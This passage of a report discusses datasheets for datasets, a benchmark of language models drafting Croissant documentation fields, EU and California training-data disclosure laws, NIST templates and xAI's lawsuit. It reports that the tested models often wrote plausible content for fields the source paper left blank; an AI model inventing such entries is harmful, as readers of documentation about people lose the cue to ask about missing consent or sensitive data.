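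Because the wish conflicts with the aim of prompting reflection, Heger and colleagues recommended instead that software adapt the form, for instance by hiding questions that don't apply to an internal dataset. Wortman Vaughan later co-wrote "Open Datasheets", which presents a machine-readable version of the datasheet. Making the datasheet machine-readable does not in itself contradict the original position, since a person can still write the answers.

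Arda and colleagues tested the more ambitious idea of having a language model read a dataset's paper and fill in all 30 Croissant fields. They scored 24 systems on 88 papers with human-checked answers. A correct answer earned full marks, and a partly correct one could earn some. Leaving out information that was in the paper, or supplying information that wasn't, earned no marks.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. It averaged 0.752 on the core fields and 0.687 on the responsible-AI fields, though the two figures come from different scoring methods. Splitting the job among several steps or specialized prompts made the results worse. The one-pass method costs about 13 cents a paper, far less than an hour of an engineer's time.

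The average hides large differences between fields:

| Field | Best system's score | Test papers with the information (of 88) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0.98 | 88 |
| How the data was collected | 0.94 | 88 |
| Known limitations | 0.87 | 85 |
| Known biases | 0.66 | 68 |
| Sensitive personal information | 0.53 | 26 |
| License | 0.42 | 22 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.25 | 11 |

The model did well on fields that almost every paper covered and poorly on those that most papers left out. Arda and colleagues found that the systems tended to write something even when they should have left the field empty. This is a serious fault in documentation about people, because a reader who sees a blank under sensitive information knows to ask about it, but may not ask if the field contains a plausible sentence that the creators never wrote. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes,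 but no model can extract information that isn't in the paper.

For this reason, Arda and colleagues propose that software write a draft and the dataset's creators check it, with special attention to the fields where models do badly. However, in their own data, what annotators accepted as correct depended heavily on which draft they had seen. Annotators had produced the original answers by correcting drafts from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten papers, the researchers repeated the process with drafts from GPT-5.4. When the models were scored on those same papers against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Dataset creators might correct more because they know their data better than outside annotators do, but they may also be in more of a hurry.

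Considering each datasheet question separately resolves some of the dispute. Software can count instances, find duplicates and report missing values from the files, and a person gains little insight from doing this by hand. Bandy and Vincent used this kind of check to find thousands of repeated books in BookCorpus. A language model can also draft answers about purpose and methods when a paper describes them. But it can't determine what people agreed to if nobody kept the consent form, or why the creators left some instances out if they never wrote down the reason. It also can't guarantee that someone will correct errors next year.

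The questions about harm and unsuitable uses are the hardest to assign to either a person or a model. A model can easily suggest risks, and might well suggest more than the five practitioners who answered "no". But these are the questions where Gebru and colleagues most wanted creators to think for themselves, and none of these studies compares how much people reflect when they write their own answers with how much they reflect when they correct a model's draft. Until someone does, it is a sensible precaution for creators to write their own answers before looking at the model's suggestions.

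## What laws on training data ask for, and the dispute over accountability

Datasheets are voluntary, but some developers now have a legal duty to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act imposes two such duties, and California's AB 2013 imposes a third. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary documentation templates.

None of the four texts cites "Datasheets for Datasets", although the NIST draft's bibliography is still blank. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the public disclosure rules partly to academics' calls for "nutrition facts for AI". That idea is behind the Dataset Nutrition Label, a separate proposal, so the paper is weak evidence that datasheets influenced the law.

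### The EU's "datasheets" for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act uses the word "datasheets" in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that makes such a system must prepare technical documentation for it. Under *Annex IV*, point 2(d), this includes, "where relevant", datasheets on the training methods and training data. They must cover the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the company obtained, selected, labeled and cleaned it.

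The EU drafters' use of the word "datasheets" doesn't show that they had read Gebru and colleagues. Engineers have long used the word for such documents, and any sensible description of training data would cover the content the two versions share. The EU's version also covers training methods, which the paper's 57 questions leave out.

The duty doesn't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to start. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2028.

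Even then, the public won't see these datasheets. Companies write technical documentation for regulators and for the bodies that assess products before sale.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to publish a summary of their training data that follows a European Commission template. The template mostly covers data sources, such as public datasets, licensed collections and crawled websites. This requirement took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year.

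AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to Californians, whether free or paid, and covers releases back to January 2022. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics that a developer must address on its website:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
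- the number of data points, which may be an estimate
- the types of data
- whether copyright or other intellectual property rights cover any of it
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
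- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law requires a "high-level summary" of these topics but doesn't define how detailed it must be. It also sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

### NIST's voluntary templates

The NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), appeared in July. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a revised text to the US committee that contributes to international AI standards. The draft uses words such as "shall" only to define what a company must do to claim that its documents conform.

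The basic template has seven main fields for a dataset but requires only the one that identifies it, so a page with just a name and version number could conform. The draft also has a more detailed "default profile", in which a company must describe the dataset's composition and state what personal information it is known to contain. Many other fields are required only under certain conditions. For example, a risk analysis is mandatory only if someone has already publicly traced harm to the dataset or a similar one.

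The draft makes most fields of the basic template optional, whereas NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) recommended filling in every field. But the draft also narrows the information that companies are advised to leave out, from "legally compromising" to "legally impermissible". A record that a company trained on pirated books would be legally compromising, but no law generally forbids the company to publish that fact.

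Some of the advice addresses problems that Heger and colleagues found among practitioners. NIST recommends splitting the writing among the people who did each part of the work, and counting that writing in performance reviews. The default profile also requires a version identifier for the document itself, which would help readers spot an outdated copy.

### Five datasheet questions compared

The table shows how far each text covers five subjects from the datasheet. The NIST column refers to the default profile.

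| Datasheet question | EU "datasheets" (high-risk) | EU public summary | AB 2013 | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (7 and 23) | Yes, how the company selected the data | No | No | Optional |
| Pay of data workers (24) | No | No | No | No |
| Consent (29) | No | No | No, only whether personal information is present | Recommended where collection would require informed consent |
| Known errors (13) | Partly, through cleaning methods | No | Partly, through cleaning and its purpose | Partly, through limitations that users might miss |
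| Uses to avoid (41) | Not for the dataset | No | No | Optional |
| Who may read the answers | Regulators and assessment bodies | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, if the company publishes them |

No column has a plain yes for more than one question, and none covers what the data workers earned. A worker who labels violent images for a few dollars an hour could appear in a datasheet under question 24, but not in any of the other four documents.

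The law does cover consent, despite the blanks under it. The General Data Protection Regulation separately governs when a company may use personal data in Europe, and requires it to tell people the purpose when it collects data from them. But that notice goes to the people whose data is collected, and someone choosing a dataset or model may never see it.

The EU's high-risk rules also come closer to requiring "uses to avoid" than the table suggests. The technical documentation must include the system's intended purpose, its limitations and any foreseeable unintended outcomes. This is useful to a regulator looking at one hiring tool, but it won't help the next developer who uses the same dataset for something else.

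### What developers have published

OpenAI's statement under AB 2013 covers its systems together. According to Popular AI, the statement divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that copyright holders can't tell from the statement whether their work is included. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls both OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements high-level, and OpenAI's especially general.

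Such statements are of a little use. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of their drawings. A summary may narrow the search by naming a source and a collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

In Europe, the most detailed training data summaries came from small developers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five summaries. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM, and the Swiss AI summary for Apertus got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for Phi failed. As of March 2026, the researchers had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

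These grades come from the researchers' own framework, so a pass is not a legal finding. Mozilla supported the work and employs Gahntz to lead its AI policy. Still, the summaries themselves are good evidence that a small team can write one. The large companies' absence is harder to interpret, because in March the Commission still had no power to penalize them.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition similarly found training data to be among the subjects developers disclosed least about, especially how they acquired the data and what its characteristics were. That edition came out before AB 2013 took effect, so it doesn't measure what the law has changed.

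### xAI's case against California

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* traces the early filings. The company argues that the state is taking its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and compelling it to speak, contrary to the First. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague.

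Sokhansanj, writing before the ruling, thought the trade-secret claim depended on how much detail the law requires. If the state accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI would have to show that its own statement would reveal more. xAI's stronger argument is that AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, when developers may have reasonably expected to keep their sources secret.

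The dispute over compelled speech is mainly about which legal test applies. US courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. California says the summaries disclose such facts and help people compare systems. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to have a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to it. Sokhansanj warned that xAI's narrower reading of the precedents could also endanger disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

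Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied a moderately strict test and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, and the constitutional claims will remain open whatever the court decides.

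California's lawyers defend AB 2013 against xAI's challenge by stressing that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Requiring less detail makes the law easier to defend in court but also makes the disclosures less informative. If California later insisted on lists of websites or books, it would strengthen the trade-secret argument it is now resisting. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends.

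### Whether documentation makes anyone accountable

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued for disclosure in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever larger language models. They said that people can't contest what they can't see, that documentation makes accountability possible, and that undocumented data leaves people with no recourse when it causes harm. They therefore advised developers to budget for documentation and to build datasets no larger than they could document.

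In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), two lawyers who filed a brief on California's side, write that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. The public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. This is a strong example of the value of access to the dataset itself, which AB 2013 doesn't provide. A developer who didn't know about the material could have written an honest summary without mentioning it.

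Kate Crawford, who co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets", had doubts about transparency before the first draft appeared. In *Seeing without Knowing*, first published online in 2016, Ananny and Crawford argued that looking inside a system is not enough to hold anyone responsible for it. Exposure may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on what they see. Their argument is compatible with writing datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues never presented as a complete remedy, but it is a problem for a law that mainly requires publishing a web page.

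Shen and colleagues turn that general doubt into three objections, which they call gaps. The first is that the laws don't require the information needed to achieve their aims. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their medical records needs to be able to ask about those records and get a yes or no, but the laws require only a general description, such as whether the data includes personal information.

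A datasheet has the same defect, since people can't look themselves up in it. It is more useful to readers concerned with consent or working conditions, who can find the exact wording people agreed to and what workers were paid, if the dataset's creator answered those questions.

The second gap is enforcement. Outsiders who can only query a finished model have little chance of checking a summary of its training data. A model can be trained on a text without ever repeating it, and its answers can't show whether the people in that data consented. Tests for undisclosed data work only if the tester already has a particular text to look for. Shen and colleagues therefore think challenges may have to come from workers, data sellers or consumers who know that a statement is false.

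Datasheets also rely on the writer's word, but they were meant to accompany a dataset that the reader can open. Bandy and Vincent could check BookCorpus because they had the files. Readers can't check a summary of secret data against the data itself, so a claim in it deserves less trust than the same claim in a public dataset's datasheet.

On this point the EU's high-risk rules look stronger than the public ones. Article 74 of the AI Act lets market regulators see the training data as well as the documents when they need it for their work. From December 2027, regulators with enough staff could catch a false "datasheet" by checking it against the dataset, but everyone else would have to rely on them to do so.

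The third gap is between publishing information and changing conduct. Shen and colleagues cite older research outside AI, including a study by Fung and colleagues of 18 disclosure policies, which found that such policies often fail or backfire. Other work they cite suggests that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. These findings make it less likely that customers will choose a chatbot by reading about its data. They matter less if the main readers are journalists, regulators and lawyers, who need only one useful fact to start an inquiry.

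A legal summary is also unlikely to prompt the early reflection that datasheets were meant to encourage. By the time OpenAI published its statement, it had been collecting data for about seven years. A law could require developers to answer some questions before collection starts, but neither California's law nor the EU's public summary requirement does.

Orr's criticism would still apply even if companies published far more detail. Orr argues that knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why someone put it there, and that those reasons determine whose data a company takes and whose interests it protects. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run crawlers that collect web pages, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose pages. Research on crawling suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. The description "publicly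 available internet data" in a summary is true whichever rule the crawler follows.

This objection applies less to the datasheet than to AB 2013. The datasheet's first question is about purpose, and others cover how the creators chose a sample and, if it isn't representative, why not. But it has no question about the options they rejected or who disagreed. Orr also complains that documentation turns messy, improvised work into a neat story after the fact. This fairly describes many datasheets, since creators answer most of the questions once the work is done.

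If the law required companies to give reasons, a company could invent a respectable reason more easily than a false number, and outsiders would find it harder to disprove. Compelled explanations would probably also be harder to defend in an American court than compelled facts, because California's case depends on the summaries being factual. NIST's draft suggests a more practical approach, in which developers keep internal records at each milestone and write the public document from them later. Records made at the time are harder to tidy up afterwards, and a regulator or court could ask to see them.
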